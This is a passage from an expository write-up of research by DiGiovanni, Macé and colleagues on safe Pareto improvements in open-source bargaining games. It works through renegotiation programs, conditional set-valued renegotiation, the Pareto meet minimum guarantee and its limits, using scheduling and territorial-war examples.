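Oesterheld and Conitzer had already considered agreements of this form, in which the parties play as usual but choose at random among efficient outcomes if their demands are incompatible. Macé and colleagues say the newer theory differs in that nobody imposes the agreement from outside. The theory therefore has to show that each player, choosing alone, would want a program that implements the agreement.

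### Better afterwards and preferred beforehand

Proposition 1 concerns payoffs *ex post*, when both players have transformed their programs. It doesn't show whether a player that can transform only its own program would prefer *ex ante* to do so.

A player can benefit from an improvement in every clash and still expect to lose overall by having offered it. In the doomsday example, B may have threatened to use the device because it expected a frightened counterpart to accept the 80 per cent demand. If counterparts are less willing to yield to a B that might leave the device unused, the milder clashes may not make up for the lost concessions. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe the general worry that players might turn down a Pareto improvement to avoid losing bargaining power.

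The worry disappears if renegotiation has no effect on how anyone bargains. Macé and colleagues argue this informally, using two countries that can commit to replace war with something less bad if both name the same replacement. Suppose each country also commits to a bargaining strategy that it will use whether or not the replacement is in force. Then neither country can lose by naming a replacement, because it makes no difference if bargaining succeeds, and if bargaining fails, both countries do better than they would in a war.

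### The non-punishment assumption

In the program game, players can't just agree to hold their bargaining strategies fixed, because an opponent's program can read the renegotiation code and react to it. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that players are certain that renegotiation won't be punished. They state this as Assumption 4, which has two parts. It covers any pair of programs $p_i$ and $p_j$ that don't succeed in renegotiating with each other, where $p_i$ is a renegotiation program that player $i$ might use and $p_j$ is a program to which player $i$ gives some probability.

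1. $p_j(p_i) = p_j(p_i^{\text{def}})$. The other player's program treats player $i$'s renegotiation program exactly as it would have treated the default inside it.
2. If $p_i^{\text{def}}$ is a program that player $i$ would use in a subjective equilibrium given its beliefs, and $p_j$ is a renegotiation program, then $p_i^{\text{def}}(p_j) = p_i^{\text{def}}(p_j^{\text{def}})$. Player $i$'s own default treats the other's renegotiation program exactly as it would have treated the default inside that one.

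They make this assumption because a renegotiation program that fails to renegotiate behaves just like its default, so it would be odd to respond to the two differently. Whether players can reasonably be certain of this is a separate question from what follows if they are.

The running example shows how much the first part requires. Player 2's conceding program yields only to the exact text "always slot 1", so it doesn't yield to a renegotiation program with that default, whose text is longer. At the earlier probabilities of 0.4 for the conceding program and 0.6 for "always slot 2", the flat demand is worth 1.2, while the renegotiating version is worth 0.

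These beliefs violate Assumption 4, and a player who holds them should not renegotiate. So the paper's result about renegotiation does not cover its example of miscoordination, unless we rewrite the conceding program to yield both to "always slot 1" and to any renegotiation program with that default. The change is small and seems natural, since player 2 has the same reason to yield to both. But the example shows that the assumption excludes programs that compare texts letter by letter, as the copy-matching program for the Prisoner's Dilemma does.

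### The proof by cases

DiGiovanni and colleagues show in Proposition 2 that players whose beliefs satisfy Assumption 4 can always switch to renegotiation without loss. Suppose every player who doesn't renegotiate in a subjective equilibrium switches to a renegotiation program with their old program as the default, while the other players keep their programs. The new programs and the old beliefs then also form a subjective equilibrium, whichever renegotiation functions the switching players use.

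To prove this, let $p_i^*$ be player $i$'s old program, which doesn't renegotiate, and let $p_i'$ be the new version. Consider any program $p_j$ that player $i$ thinks the other player might submit.

**The other program does not renegotiate.** The new program goes to line 8 and plays $p_i^*(p_j)$, the action the old program would have played. By the first part of the assumption, $p_j$ responds to the new program as it would have responded to the old one. Both actions are the same as before, so player $i$'s payoff is unchanged.

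**The other program renegotiates, but to a different outcome.** Both programs reach line 6 and play their parts of the default outcome, so the actions are $p_i^*(p_j^{\text{def}})$ and $p_j^{\text{def}}(p_i^*)$. If player $i$ had submitted the old program $p_i^*$ instead, the other program would have gone to line 8, because $p_i^*$ doesn't renegotiate, and played the same action, $p_j^{\text{def}}(p_i^*)$. The old program would have played $p_i^*(p_j)$, which equals $p_i^*(p_j^{\text{def}})$ by the second part of the assumption, so the payoff is again unchanged.

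The proof needs this second part because an old program may react to renegotiation code. Suppose player 1's program plays slot 2 against any renegotiation program and slot 1 against everything else. Player 2 submits a renegotiating version of "always slot 2". Against it, player 1's old program plays slot 2 and earns 1. If player 1 wraps the old program in renegotiation code, it becomes player 1's default and reads only player 2's default, "always slot 2", so it plays slot 1. Unless the two renegotiation functions agree on an improvement, the players choose different slots and player 1 gets 0.

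**The other program renegotiates to the same outcome.** Both programs reach line 4, and player $i$ gets $u_i(\mathbf{rn}(\hat{\mathbf{a}}))$, which is at least $u_i(\hat{\mathbf{a}})$. We still need to show that player $i$ would have earned no more than $u_i(\hat{\mathbf{a}})$ with the old program. As before, this holds if the old program responds to $p_j$ as it would to $p_j^{\text{def}}$. The formal wording of Assumption 4 doesn't quite fit this step, because it covers only programs that fail to renegotiate with each other, and $p_i'$ and $p_j$ succeed. DiGiovanni and colleagues' informal version does cover it, because that version applies to the program player $i$ actually uses in equilibrium, and the old program never renegotiates with anyone.

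The following table lists the cases where player 1's old program is "always slot 1" and the new program keeps that as its default but moves missed meetings to slot 3.

| Player 2's program | Old payoff | New payoff | Line reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always slot 2" | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Conceding program, rewritten to treat a renegotiation program like its default | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| "Always slot 2" with renegotiation, missed meetings moved to slot 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
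| "Always slot 2" with renegotiation, missed meetings moved to slot 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The new program does at least as well against every program that player $i$ considers possible, so it does at least as well on average, whatever probabilities the player attaches to them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_j \sim \beta_i}\, U_i(p_i', p_j) \ge \mathbb{E}_{p_j \sim \beta_i}\, U_i(p_i^*, p_j).$$

For example, suppose player 1 assigns a probability of 0.4 to the rewritten conceding program, 0.4 to plain "always slot 2", and 0.2 to the program in the last row. The flat demand has an expected utility of 1.2, and adding renegotiation raises it to 1.4. Player 1 still demands slot 1 and gets it as often as before.

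Both sides of the inequality use the same belief $\beta_i$, so the argument would fail if choosing to renegotiate changed that belief. This could happen, for example, if a player thinks the other reasons as it does and so treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. Macé and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each agent either regards its choice as negligible evidence about the others' choices or ignores such evidence when choosing.

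The paper's appendix proves the result for any number of players. The cases are the same, except that the whole group goes back to its default programs if any player refuses to renegotiate or proposes a different outcome.

### What the result leaves open

Proposition 2 shows only that renegotiation is at least as good for the player as the alternative. In the equilibria to which it applies, the two are equally good. The old program was already the best available to the player, so the new one can't have a higher expected utility. If the player had seen any chance of gaining from a matching proposal, a renegotiation program would have had a higher expected utility than the old program, and the old program would not have been part of an equilibrium. The proposition therefore gives a reason to switch only to players who see no chance of gaining.

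A player who is certain that the other won't renegotiate has no reason to add renegotiation code and no reason to leave it out. If each player is certain that the other won't renegotiate, they could both leave the code out, be right about each other, and still end up in conflict.

DiGiovanni and colleagues deal with this by adding a tie-breaking rule that a player always chooses a renegotiation program over one that doesn't renegotiate if the two have the same expected utility. Their reason is that players plausibly prefer strategies with more opportunities for coordination. With this rule, every player whose beliefs satisfy Assumption 4 renegotiates.

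Small considerations can break such a tie in either direction. Even a slight effort to write or check the extra code would deter a player who is certain that it will never be used. But any chance of meeting a matching program raises expected utility by that chance multiplied by the size of the improvement. When the improvement is the difference between a doomsday device and an ordinary struggle for power, even a very small chance can outweigh the effort. The rule therefore matters mainly for players who are completely certain about each other, which few real parties are.

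A more serious limitation is that the selection problem remains. The proposition implies only that each player adopts *some* renegotiation program, which may be one that the other's program will never match. Macé and colleagues describe two parties to a territorial dispute who would both rather draw lots than fight. One accepts only a lottery that reflects each side's chance of winning the war, while the other accepts only even odds. In the made-up war of the previous section, the lotteries are worth (7, 3) and (5, 5) and the war is worth (5, 1). Neither side would do worse under the other's lottery than in the war, but the proposals differ in line 3, so the war goes ahead.

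Expected-utility maximisers can have good reason to insist in this way. Suppose player 1 in the Scheduling Game expects to face "always slot 2" with renegotiation. It assigns probability $r$ to player 2's function moving missed meetings to slot 1, and the remaining probability to the function moving them to slot 3. This belief is plausible because player 2 gets 1 from either meeting. Player 1 then expects $3r$ from proposing slot 1 and $1 - r$ from proposing slot 3, so slot 1 is the better proposal whenever $r$ is above one quarter. If player 2 reasons the same way about slot 2, both players submit renegotiation programs, but their proposals don't match and both get 0.

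## How can agents who want different improvements still agree on one?

A program that proposes a single improvement fails against every opponent that proposes a different one. In the last example, player 1 had to choose between proposing slot 1, worth $3r$, and proposing slot 3, worth $1-r$, where $r$ was the probability that player 2 would propose slot 1. Player 1 preferred either meeting to none but could propose only one.

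DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this selection problem by letting each program specify a set of improvements its player would accept. If the sets overlap, the programs play an outcome from the overlap; otherwise, they play their defaults. In the full scheme, conditional set-valued renegotiation (CSR), the set a program specifies can also depend on the other program. Under certain assumptions about beliefs, CSR gives each player at least that player's lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes. In the Scheduling Game, that minimum is 1 for each player, compared with 0 for a missed meeting.

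### From single proposals to sets

With sets, player 1 can accept both slot 1 and slot 3. This pays 3 against one of the possible opponents and 1 against the other, so its expected utility is

$$3r + (1-r) = 1 + 2r,$$

which is more than either single proposal is worth whenever $r$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. If player 2 reasons the same way and accepts slots 2 and 3, the two sets overlap at slot 3 and the players meet there.

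Player 1 can do this without giving up its hope of slot 1. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, player 1 thinks that slot 2 is probably the only efficient outcome player 2 will accept, but that player 2 may also accept slot 1. Player 1 can then name a set that contains slot 1 and every outcome that is no better than slot 1 for either player. If player 2 rejects slot 1, the two players' sets may still overlap at something better than a missed meeting. If player 2 accepts slot 1, player 1 gets it, because the programs always pick an outcome that is efficient within the overlap, and slot 1 is better than anything else in player 1's set.

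### Why the set has to depend on the other program

A player that names the same set against everyone can lose by making it larger. Suppose, for example, that the players can also agree on lotteries, such as a two-thirds chance of slot 1 and a one-third chance of no meeting. This lottery is worth 2 to player 1 and two-thirds to player 2. Player 1 plans to accept slot 1 or the lottery and is considering adding slot 3.

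Player 1 thinks player 2 may be strict and accept only slots 2 and 3, or moderate and accept any improvement that gives player 1 a payoff of at most 2. These improvements include the lottery and slot 3 but not slot 1. Player 1's payoffs are as follows.

| What player 1 accepts | Against the strict player 2 | Against the moderate player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 and the lottery | 0 | 2 |
| Slot 1, the lottery and slot 3 | 1 | 2 or 1 |
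| Slot 1 and the lottery, plus slot 3 only if player 2 is strict | 1 | 2 |

In the second row, the overlap with the moderate player 2 contains both the lottery and slot 3. Neither is better for both players, so the programs could pick either. If they pick slot 3, perhaps because it is more equal, player 1 gets 1 instead of 2. If player 1 thinks player 2 is probably moderate, it may therefore leave slot 3 out. The players then miss the meeting if player 2 turns out to be strict.

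The numbers are made up, but DiGiovanni and colleagues make the same point in their Example 4.2. In their remedy, shown in the bottom row, player 1 adds slot 3 only against an opponent that would otherwise leave player 1 with nothing. This is possible because each program can read the other.

Formally, player $i$ has a set-valued renegotiation function $\mathbf{RN}^i$, which takes the other player's function $\mathbf{RN}^j$ and a default outcome $\mathbf{a}$, and returns a set of outcomes. Every outcome in the set must be at least as good for both players as the default:

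$$\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{a}') \ge \mathbf{u}(\mathbf{a}) \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{a}' \in \mathbf{RN}^i(\mathbf{RN}^j, \mathbf{a}),$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ lists both players' payoffs and the inequality holds for each of them. For at least one default, the set must also contain an outcome that is strictly better for somebody. The set may be empty, which means that player $i$ refuses every improvement on that default. Two functions that each waited for the other's answer would never finish, but program games already exclude programs that fail to halt against each other.

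### The algorithm

A CSR program for player $i$ combines a function $\mathbf{RN}^i$ with a default program $p_i^{\text{def}}$. Given the other player's program $p_j$, it works as follows.

| Line | What player $i$'s program does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Checks whether $p_j$ is also a CSR program, with some function $\mathbf{RN}^j$ and some default $p_j^{\text{def}}$ |
| 2 | If so, works out the outcome $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ that the two defaults would produce |
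| 3 | Finds the agreement set $I = \mathbf{RN}^1(\mathbf{RN}^2, \hat{\mathbf{a}}) \cap \mathbf{RN}^2(\mathbf{RN}^1, \hat{\mathbf{a}})$, which contains the outcomes that both players accept |
| 4–5 | If $I$ is not empty, replaces $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ with $\mathbf{sel}(I)$, the outcome that a shared rule picks from it |
| 6 | Plays player $i$'s part of $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ |
| 7–8 | If $p_j$ is not a CSR program, plays $p_i^{\text{def}}(p_j)$ |

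Suppose the defaults are the demands "always slot 1" and "always slot 2". After a missed meeting, player 1 accepts slots 1 and 3, and player 2 accepts slots 2 and 3. The agreement set in line 3 contains only slot 3, so the rule has to pick it in line 5, and both programs play it in line 6.

The simpler renegotiation program checks at line 3 whether the two proposals are equal, while CSR checks whether the two sets overlap. If both players always name single-outcome sets, the two algorithms do the same thing.

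### Picking an outcome from the agreement set

The rule in line 5 is a selection function, which takes a set of outcomes and returns one that is efficient within that set. That outcome may still be inefficient in the game as a whole. For example, Slot 3 is inefficient in the Scheduling Game, but a selection function returns it if it is the only outcome both players accept.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also require the selection function to be transitive. Suppose the rule picks $\mathbf{sel}(S)$ from a set $S$, and the players add further outcomes $S'$ that are all at least as good for everyone as that choice. The rule's new choice must then also be at least as good for everyone as the old one:

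$$\text{if } \mathbf{u}(\mathbf{x}) \ge \mathbf{u}(\mathbf{sel}(S)) \text{ for every } \mathbf{x} \in S', \text{ then } \mathbf{u}(\mathbf{sel}(S \cup S')) \ge \mathbf{u}(\mathbf{sel}(S)).$$

A rule that picks the largest total payoff, with a fixed order for breaking ties, meets this condition. A rule that violates it might pick the most equal outcome from a set of two and player 1's favourite from any larger set. Suppose the players agree on two outcomes with payoffs (1.5, 1.5) and (2, 1), so the rule picks (1.5, 1.5). Player 2 then offers a third outcome with payoffs (1.5, 1.6), which is no worse for player 1 than (1.5, 1.5), and player 1 accepts it. The rule now picks (2, 1), and player 2's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1 because it offered an improvement. Such a rule would give players a reason to keep their sets small.

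Both programs have to use the same selection function to pick an outcome from the agreement set. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the players don't have to bargain over which function to use, even though one could always pick player 1's favourite and another could always pick player 2's. This is because the players can get any result they could have reached under one function by naming different sets under another. Suppose both players accept slots 1 and 2, and a function that favours player 2 picks slot 2. If the players instead use a function that favours player 1, player 2 can remove slot 1 from its set, which leaves slot 2 as the only outcome they agree on. In general, the players can each replace their set with the single outcome that the old function would have picked, and every function then has to pick that outcome.

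DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a procedure for choosing a selection function. Each player submits a CSR program for every possible selection function, with the same default in each program. One player, chosen arbitrarily, names a selection function, and the others then report theirs in turn. If all the reports match, the players use their programs for that selection function. Otherwise, they use their defaults. A player that expects the same range of results under every selection function has no reason to reject the first player's choice.

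The translation shows that every outcome is possible under every rule, but not that players will expect each outcome to be as likely under one rule as under another. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé and colleagues add this as a separate claim, which they call reasonable but don't try to prove. They think players would not expect others to bargain more or less aggressively because of the rule, since any player the rule disadvantages can name a smaller set. If they are right, the players face a pure coordination problem, where they must choose the same rule but don't care which. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare this to agreeing on a programming language. This problem is much easier than the original one, but the players still have to solve it, and the theory assumes they have.

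### The Pareto meet minimum

The CSR guarantee uses a payoff profile that DiGiovanni and colleagues call the Pareto meet minimum (PMM), following the economist Matthew Rabin. If $E$ is the set of efficient outcomes in the base game, then

$$\mathbf{u}^{\text{PMM}} = \Big( \min_{\mathbf{a} \in E} u_1(\mathbf{a}),\; \min_{\mathbf{a} \in E} u_2(\mathbf{a}) \Big).$$

Each player's PMM payoff is the least it gets in any efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, worth (3, 1), and slot 2, worth (1, 3). Player 1 gets its minimum of 1 in slot 2, and player 2 gets its minimum of 1 in slot 1, so the PMM is (1, 1). Lotteries between the two slots are also efficient, but they give each player at least 1, so they don't change the PMM. Because the two minimums come from different outcomes, the PMM need not be efficient. Here it has the same payoffs as slot 3, which is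 inefficient.

Macé and colleagues give the example of two countries dividing a territory worth 100, where any split is possible and each country loses 50 if they go to war. The worst efficient outcome for each country is to hand over the whole territory and get 0. A country guaranteed its PMM payoff therefore does at least as well as if it had given in completely, and it avoids the loss of 50.

### The Pareto meet projection

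To reach the PMM, a player adds certain improvements to the set it would otherwise have named. For player $i$ and an outcome $\mathbf{a}$, these improvements form the Pareto meet projection (PMP):

$$\text{PMP}_i(\mathbf{a}) = \Big\{ \tilde{\mathbf{a}} : u_i(\tilde{\mathbf{a}}) \ge \max\{u_i^{\text{PMM}}, u_i(\mathbf{a})\} \;\text{ and }\; u_j(\tilde{\mathbf{a}}) = \max\{u_j^{\text{PMM}}, u_j(\mathbf{a})\} \Big\}.$$

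If the other player would get less than its PMM payoff in outcome $\mathbf{a}$, the projection raises its payoff exactly to that level, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Player $i$ must get at least its own PMM payoff and at least what it had in $\mathbf{a}$.

A missed meeting is worth (0, 0), so player 1's projection contains every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1. These outcomes are slot 3, worth (1, 1), slot 1, worth (3, 1), and the lotteries between them. Player 2's projection contains slot 3, slot 2 and the lotteries between them. The two projections share only the payoffs (1, 1). The table below also gives the projections of two other outcomes, again including lotteries.

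| Outcome | Player 1's projection | Player 2's projection | Shared payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed meeting: (0, 0) | (1, 1) to (3, 1) | (1, 1) to (1, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Two-thirds chance of slot 2, otherwise no meeting: (⅔, 2) | (1, 2) to (2, 2) | (1, 2) to (1, 3) | (1, 2) |
| Slot 1: (3, 1) | (3, 1) only | (3, 1) only | (3, 1) |

For any CSR program $p_i$, the PMP-extension $\tilde{p}_i$ has the same default and a larger set. Against each possible program $p_j$, it adds player $i$'s projection of the outcome $\mathbf{a}(p_i, p_j)$ that the old program would have reached:

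$$\widetilde{\mathbf{RN}}^i(\mathbf{RN}^j, \hat{\mathbf{a}}) = \mathbf{RN}^i(\mathbf{RN}^j, \hat{\mathbf{a}}) \cup \text{PMP}_i\big(\mathbf{a}(p_i, p_j)\big).$$

The extension needs conditional sets because what it adds depends on the opponent. Suppose player 1's old program accepts only slot 1 after a missed meeting. If player 2 accepts only slot 2, the old program ends with a missed meeting, and the extension adds everything from slot 3 to slot 1. If player 2 accepts slot 1, the old program already gets (3, 1), and the extension adds nothing.

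The extension also avoids the problem in Example 4.2. The moderate player 2 would have agreed to the lottery worth (2, ⅔). Player 1's projection of this lottery contains only outcomes that give player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 2, so it leaves out slot 3. If player 2 accepts one of these outcomes, player 2 gains without making player 1 worse off.

### What the theorem assumes

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that, under four conditions, players can switch to PMP-extensions without expecting to do worse, and that if they all switch, each gets at least its PMM payoff.

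- **Selection function.** The players share a selection function, and it is transitive.
- **Projections.** The base game has continuous action sets, so that every outcome has a nonempty projection for each player.
- **Assumption 8(i): nobody punishes CSR.** The assumption covers every program without CSR that a player uses in a subjective equilibrium, or that the other player considers possible. Such a program $p_i$ treats a CSR program exactly as it would treat the default inside it, so $p_i(p_j) = p_i(p_j^{\text{def}})$.
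- **Assumption 8(ii): nobody punishes PMP-extension.** Player $i$ is certain that if it replaces its program with the PMP-extension, the other player's set will stay the same or gain outcomes from player $i$'s projection. For every CSR program $p_j$ that player $i$ considers possible, and every default outcome $\mathbf{a}$,

$$\mathbf{RN}^j(\widetilde{\mathbf{RN}}^i, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbf{RN}^j(\mathbf{RN}^i, \mathbf{a}) \cup V \quad \text{for some } V \subseteq \text{PMP}_i\big(\mathbf{a}(p_i, p_j)\big).$$

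Assumption 8(i) extends the earlier non-punishment assumption to CSR programs. Assumption 8(ii) is new and stronger than it may look. The other player's function takes the whole of $\widetilde{\mathbf{RN}}^i$ as input, including what player $i$ would accept from other opponents, so it could remove outcomes from its own set in response to the extension. Under the assumption, player $i$ assigns this probability zero.

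If some player gets less than its PMM payoff in a subjective equilibrium, every player can replace its program with that program's PMP-extension. By the theorem, the new programs and the old beliefs also form a subjective equilibrium, in which every player gets at least its PMM payoff.

### Adding the projection does not hurt

To prove the theorem, DiGiovanni and colleagues first show that it is enough to consider CSR programs. Any other program behaves like a CSR program that uses the original as its default and always names the empty set. If the opponent doesn't use CSR, the CSR version goes to line 8 and plays what the original would have played. If the opponent does use CSR, the agreement set is empty, so the CSR version plays the original's reply to the opponent's default. By Assumption 8(i), the original would have replied the same way to the opponent's whole program.

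Suppose player 1 replaces its program with the PMP-extension, and consider any program that player 1 thinks player 2 might submit. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the outcome of player 1's old program against player 2's program. By Assumption 8(ii), the new agreement set contains everything in the old one, and any added outcome comes from the projection $\text{PMP}_1(\mathbf{a})$, where every outcome is at least as good as $\mathbf{a}$ for both players. This leaves three possibilities.

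| Did the old agreement set contain anything? | Does it gain an outcome from the projection? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | No | The outcome is still $\mathbf{a}$ |
| No | Yes | The players move from the default outcome to an outcome in its projection, which is at least as good for both |
| Yes | Yes | The selection function may change its choice, but because it is transitive, the new choice is at least as good for both |

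Against every program player 1 considers possible, it does at least as well with the extension as with its old program, so its expected utility can't fall. The old program already maximised expected utility, so the extension does too. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so the two extensions form a subjective equilibrium under the old beliefs.

### When both players add it, they reach the PMM

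Suppose the old programs led to an outcome $\mathbf{a}$ that gave somebody less than the PMM, and both players add their projections of $\mathbf{a}$. Player 1's projection fixes player 2's payoff at the larger of its PMM payoff and what it had, and lets player 1's payoff vary upwards. Player 2's projection does the reverse. The two projections therefore meet where each player gets

$$\max\{u_i^{\text{PMM}}, u_i(\mathbf{a})\}.$$

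Both players now accept this outcome, so the agreement set isn't empty. The old agreement set may contain other outcomes that are bad for one of the players, so we still have to check that the selection function doesn't pick one of them. If the old set was empty, every outcome in the new one comes from a projection. If it wasn't, transitivity requires the new choice to be at least as good for both players as $\mathbf{a}$. Because $\mathbf{a}$ was efficient in the old set, the only old outcomes that meet this test have the same payoffs as $\mathbf{a}$. The selection function can't pick those either, because the meeting point of the projections is better than $\mathbf{a}$. It must therefore pick an outcome from one of the projections, and every such outcome gives both players at least the PMM.

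In the Scheduling Game, suppose player 1's program accepts only slot 1 after a missed meeting and player 2's accepts only slot 2. By default they get (0, 0). Their PMP-extensions have only the payoffs (1, 1) in common, so the players meet in slot 3. They never agreed that slot 3 was fair, and neither had to predict the other's proposal.

This step requires the projections to share an outcome, and nonempty projections may not. If we remove slot 3 and allow no lotteries, player 1's projection of a missed meeting contains only slot 1 and player 2's contains only slot 2, so they don't overlap. Lotteries solve the problem. For example, the players could miss the meeting half the time and otherwise toss a coin between slots 1 and 2, which gives each of them 1 on average. Macé and colleagues assume that the players can reach any weighted average of possible payoffs, which ensures that the projections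 overlap when there are two players.

In an unusual case, the published definition can also leave the players missing each other. It has each player add the projection of the outcome its old program would have reached against the other's new one, and this outcome can differ between the two players. Suppose that after a missed meeting, player 1's old program accepts only slot 2, player 2's favourite, and player 2's accepts only slot 1, player 1's favourite. Against player 2's extension, player 1's old program would have got slot 2, and the projection of slot 2 contains only slot 2, so player 1's extension adds nothing. Player 2's extension adds nothing for the same reason, and the players still miss each other. But few players would refuse their own favourite slot when giving way, and a player that adds outcomes whenever this doesn't make it worse off would not.

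### An SPI without a shared proposal

DiGiovanni and colleagues conclude in Proposition 4 that CSR is a safe Pareto improvement. Take any two set-valued renegotiation functions that include the projections the theorem calls for, and replace each player's original program $p_i$ with a CSR program that has $p_i$ as its default. Under the assumptions of Theorem 3, this transformation $\mathbf{f}$ is an SPI, and for each player

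$$U_i\big(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{p})\big) \ge \max\big\{U_i(\mathbf{p}),\; u_i^{\text{PMM}}\big\}.$$

Each player gets at least what it would have got from the original programs, and at least its PMM payoff. With the simpler renegotiation programs, the transformation was an SPI if both players used the same renegotiation function, but here their functions can differ. Besides its projection, which it must accept, a player may accept only outcomes that heavily favour it.

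### Why players add no more than the projection

If adding some improvements is harmless, players might seem to have reason to add better ones too. For example, player 1 could also accept a fair coin flip between slot 1 and slot 2, which is worth (2, 2).

But this would give player 2 a reason to be stricter. Suppose player 1 accepts only its projection of a missed meeting. Player 2 gets 1 from every outcome in that set, so it loses nothing by accepting slot 1, and player 1 may end up with 3. If player 1 also accepts the coin toss, player 2 can get 2 by refusing everything that gives it less. Player 1 then gets 2 instead of the 3 it might have had. So player 1 can no longer rule out that player 2 will respond to the larger set by removing slot 1.

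In his 2026 research agenda, DiGiovanni explains that if a player falls back only to improvements that are no better for the other side than conceding completely, the other side has no reason to hold out. By offering a set of such improvements, the player can still agree with an opponent that wants a different one. Oesterheld and Conitzer advise accepting whatever SPI the other side demands, which could give that side a reason to hold out.

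Players might also add less than the projection. A similar proof shows that player 1 can add only slot 1, and player 2 only slot 2, without expecting to lose. If both stop there, their sets don't overlap and they still miss the meeting. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that players choose the larger of two sets with the same expected utility, similar to their earlier assumption that indifferent players renegotiate. They also note that a player can extend any program this way, even one to which it has already added its favourite outcome.

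The guarantee depends on this tie-breaking assumption, but as with renegotiation itself, the assumption matters mainly for players who are completely certain about each other. The guarantee would still hold if each player added only the outcome in its projection that is worst for itself, which is slot 3 after a missed meeting. DiGiovanni and colleagues have players add the whole projection because players who accept that outcome would plausibly also accept outcomes that are better for them and no worse for the other side.

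They defend Assumption 8(ii) with the same reasoning about incentives. The projection contains no outcome that is better for player 2 and worse for player 1 than the old outcome, so they argue that player 2 has no motive to change its set in a way that harms player 1. DiGiovanni has since accepted an objection to this defence from the researcher Lukas Finnveden about whether players would have good reason to believe 8(ii). The proof of Theorem 3 assumes that they do.

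## How good is the guaranteed outcome, and why is it no better?

Guaranteeing the PMM rules out the worst conflicts, but it can leave the parties with none of what they were fighting over. The earlier example of two countries dividing a territory worth 100 is the Costly War game from *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. In that game, Aliceland and Bobbesia each expect to lose 50 in a war, and the PMM is (0, 0).

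| Outcome | Aliceland | Bobbesia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | −50 | −50 | −100 |
| PMM | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Bobbesia concedes everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The guarantee rules out war, but both countries may still end up with 0, wasting the whole 100. In that case, Aliceland would have done just as well by handing over the entire territory, and Bobbesia would have gained 100.

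The guarantee is worth more when the conflict would have been worse. In the table, each country is 100 worse off in a war than under an even split, and the guarantee recovers 50 of that. If each side lost 500 in the war, the guarantee would recover 500 out of 550, but if each lost 5, it would recover only 5 out of 55. Macé and colleagues give the example of mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, the guarantee rules out annihilation.

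In many wars, both sides prefer fighting to surrendering. In the earlier example of a war over a territory worth 10, fighting was worth 5 to one country and 1 to the other, while surrendering was worth 0 to either. Theorem 3 improves only on outcomes that give at least one party less than its PMM payoff, so it doesn't prevent this war, even though a lottery would have given each country 2 more.

The guarantee also concerns expected payoffs. In the Costly War game, tossing a coin between war and an even split gives each country 0 on average, so it meets the guarantee despite a 50 per cent chance of war. Leaving the territory empty might also be worth 0 to each country, without any fighting. The two options would then be equivalent under the theory, but not to an outsider who cared about the fighting.

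### Why a player may offer no more

Macé and colleagues use a simplified version of the game, in which each country names one replacement for war, to explain why the countries may go no further than the PMM. If Aliceland is almost certain that Bobbesia will name Aliceland's favourite outcome, (100, 0), then Aliceland should name it too and refuse anything less in the bargaining itself.

Bobbesia has reason to name an outcome that gives it nothing if it expects to win the whole territory by bargaining aggressively, and to fail only against an Aliceland that would accept no replacement except (100, 0). Naming that outcome doesn't change Bobbesia's payoff when the bargaining succeeds, and raises it by 50 when the bargaining fails. If Bobbesia has the mirror-image belief about Aliceland, each country names its own favourite and offers the other no more than 0.

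Aliceland doesn't need to be almost certain. For example, with CSR programs, suppose it considers two possible opponents. The first accepts (100, 0) if Aliceland's program never offers anybody more than the PMM, but otherwise insists on half. The second always insists on half and, if it can't get that, accepts only its projection of the war.

| What Aliceland accepts | Against the first opponent | Against the second opponent |
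|---|---|---|
| Only its projection of the war | 100 | 0 |
| Its projection and an even split | 50 | 50 |

Aliceland does better by offering only the projection whenever it thinks the first opponent is more likely than the second. If Bobbesia reasons the same way, their sets overlap only at (0, 0), although each country expected more than 50.

### Renegotiating again

Two countries at (0, 0) would both prefer a better outcome, so we might expect them to renegotiate until little is left to gain. DiGiovanni and colleagues test this idea with iterated CSR. An iterated program repeats the CSR procedure for a fixed number of rounds, $K$, using each round's result as the default for the next. It can use a different set-valued function in each round.

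The counterexample uses the Costly War game, with ten rounds and made-up numbers. In each round, Aliceland accepts any improvement that gives both countries at least 0 and gives Bobbesia no more than a limit, which starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.1 a round to 1 in the last round. Aliceland raises the limit so slowly because it expects Bobbesia to be far more generous. It thinks Bobbesia's limit on Aliceland's payoff will most likely rise by 9.9 a round and end at 99, with a small chance that it will rise by 10 a round and end at 100. Bobbesia has the same expectations about Aliceland.

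| After round | What Aliceland most expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (default) | −50, −50 | −50, −50 |
| 1 | 9.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| 5 | 49.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 10 | 99, 1 | 1, 1 |

Every round makes both countries better off, yet they finish with only 2 of the 100 they could have shared. Adding more rounds may not help, because the countries can take smaller steps in each one.

Proposition 5 generalises the example. For any number of rounds and any margin $\Delta_i > 0$ for each player, however small, there is a subjective equilibrium in which every round strictly improves on the one before and

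$$U_i(\mathbf{p}^*) \le u_i^{\text{PMM}} + \Delta_i \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

The proposition covers games that are not zero-sum and in which no two players can both get their best payoffs. It also requires a continuous range of possible payoffs that includes everything from the PMM up to the efficient outcomes. The beliefs in the proof satisfy the assumptions of Theorem 3, because each player expects its opponents' sets not to depend on its own.

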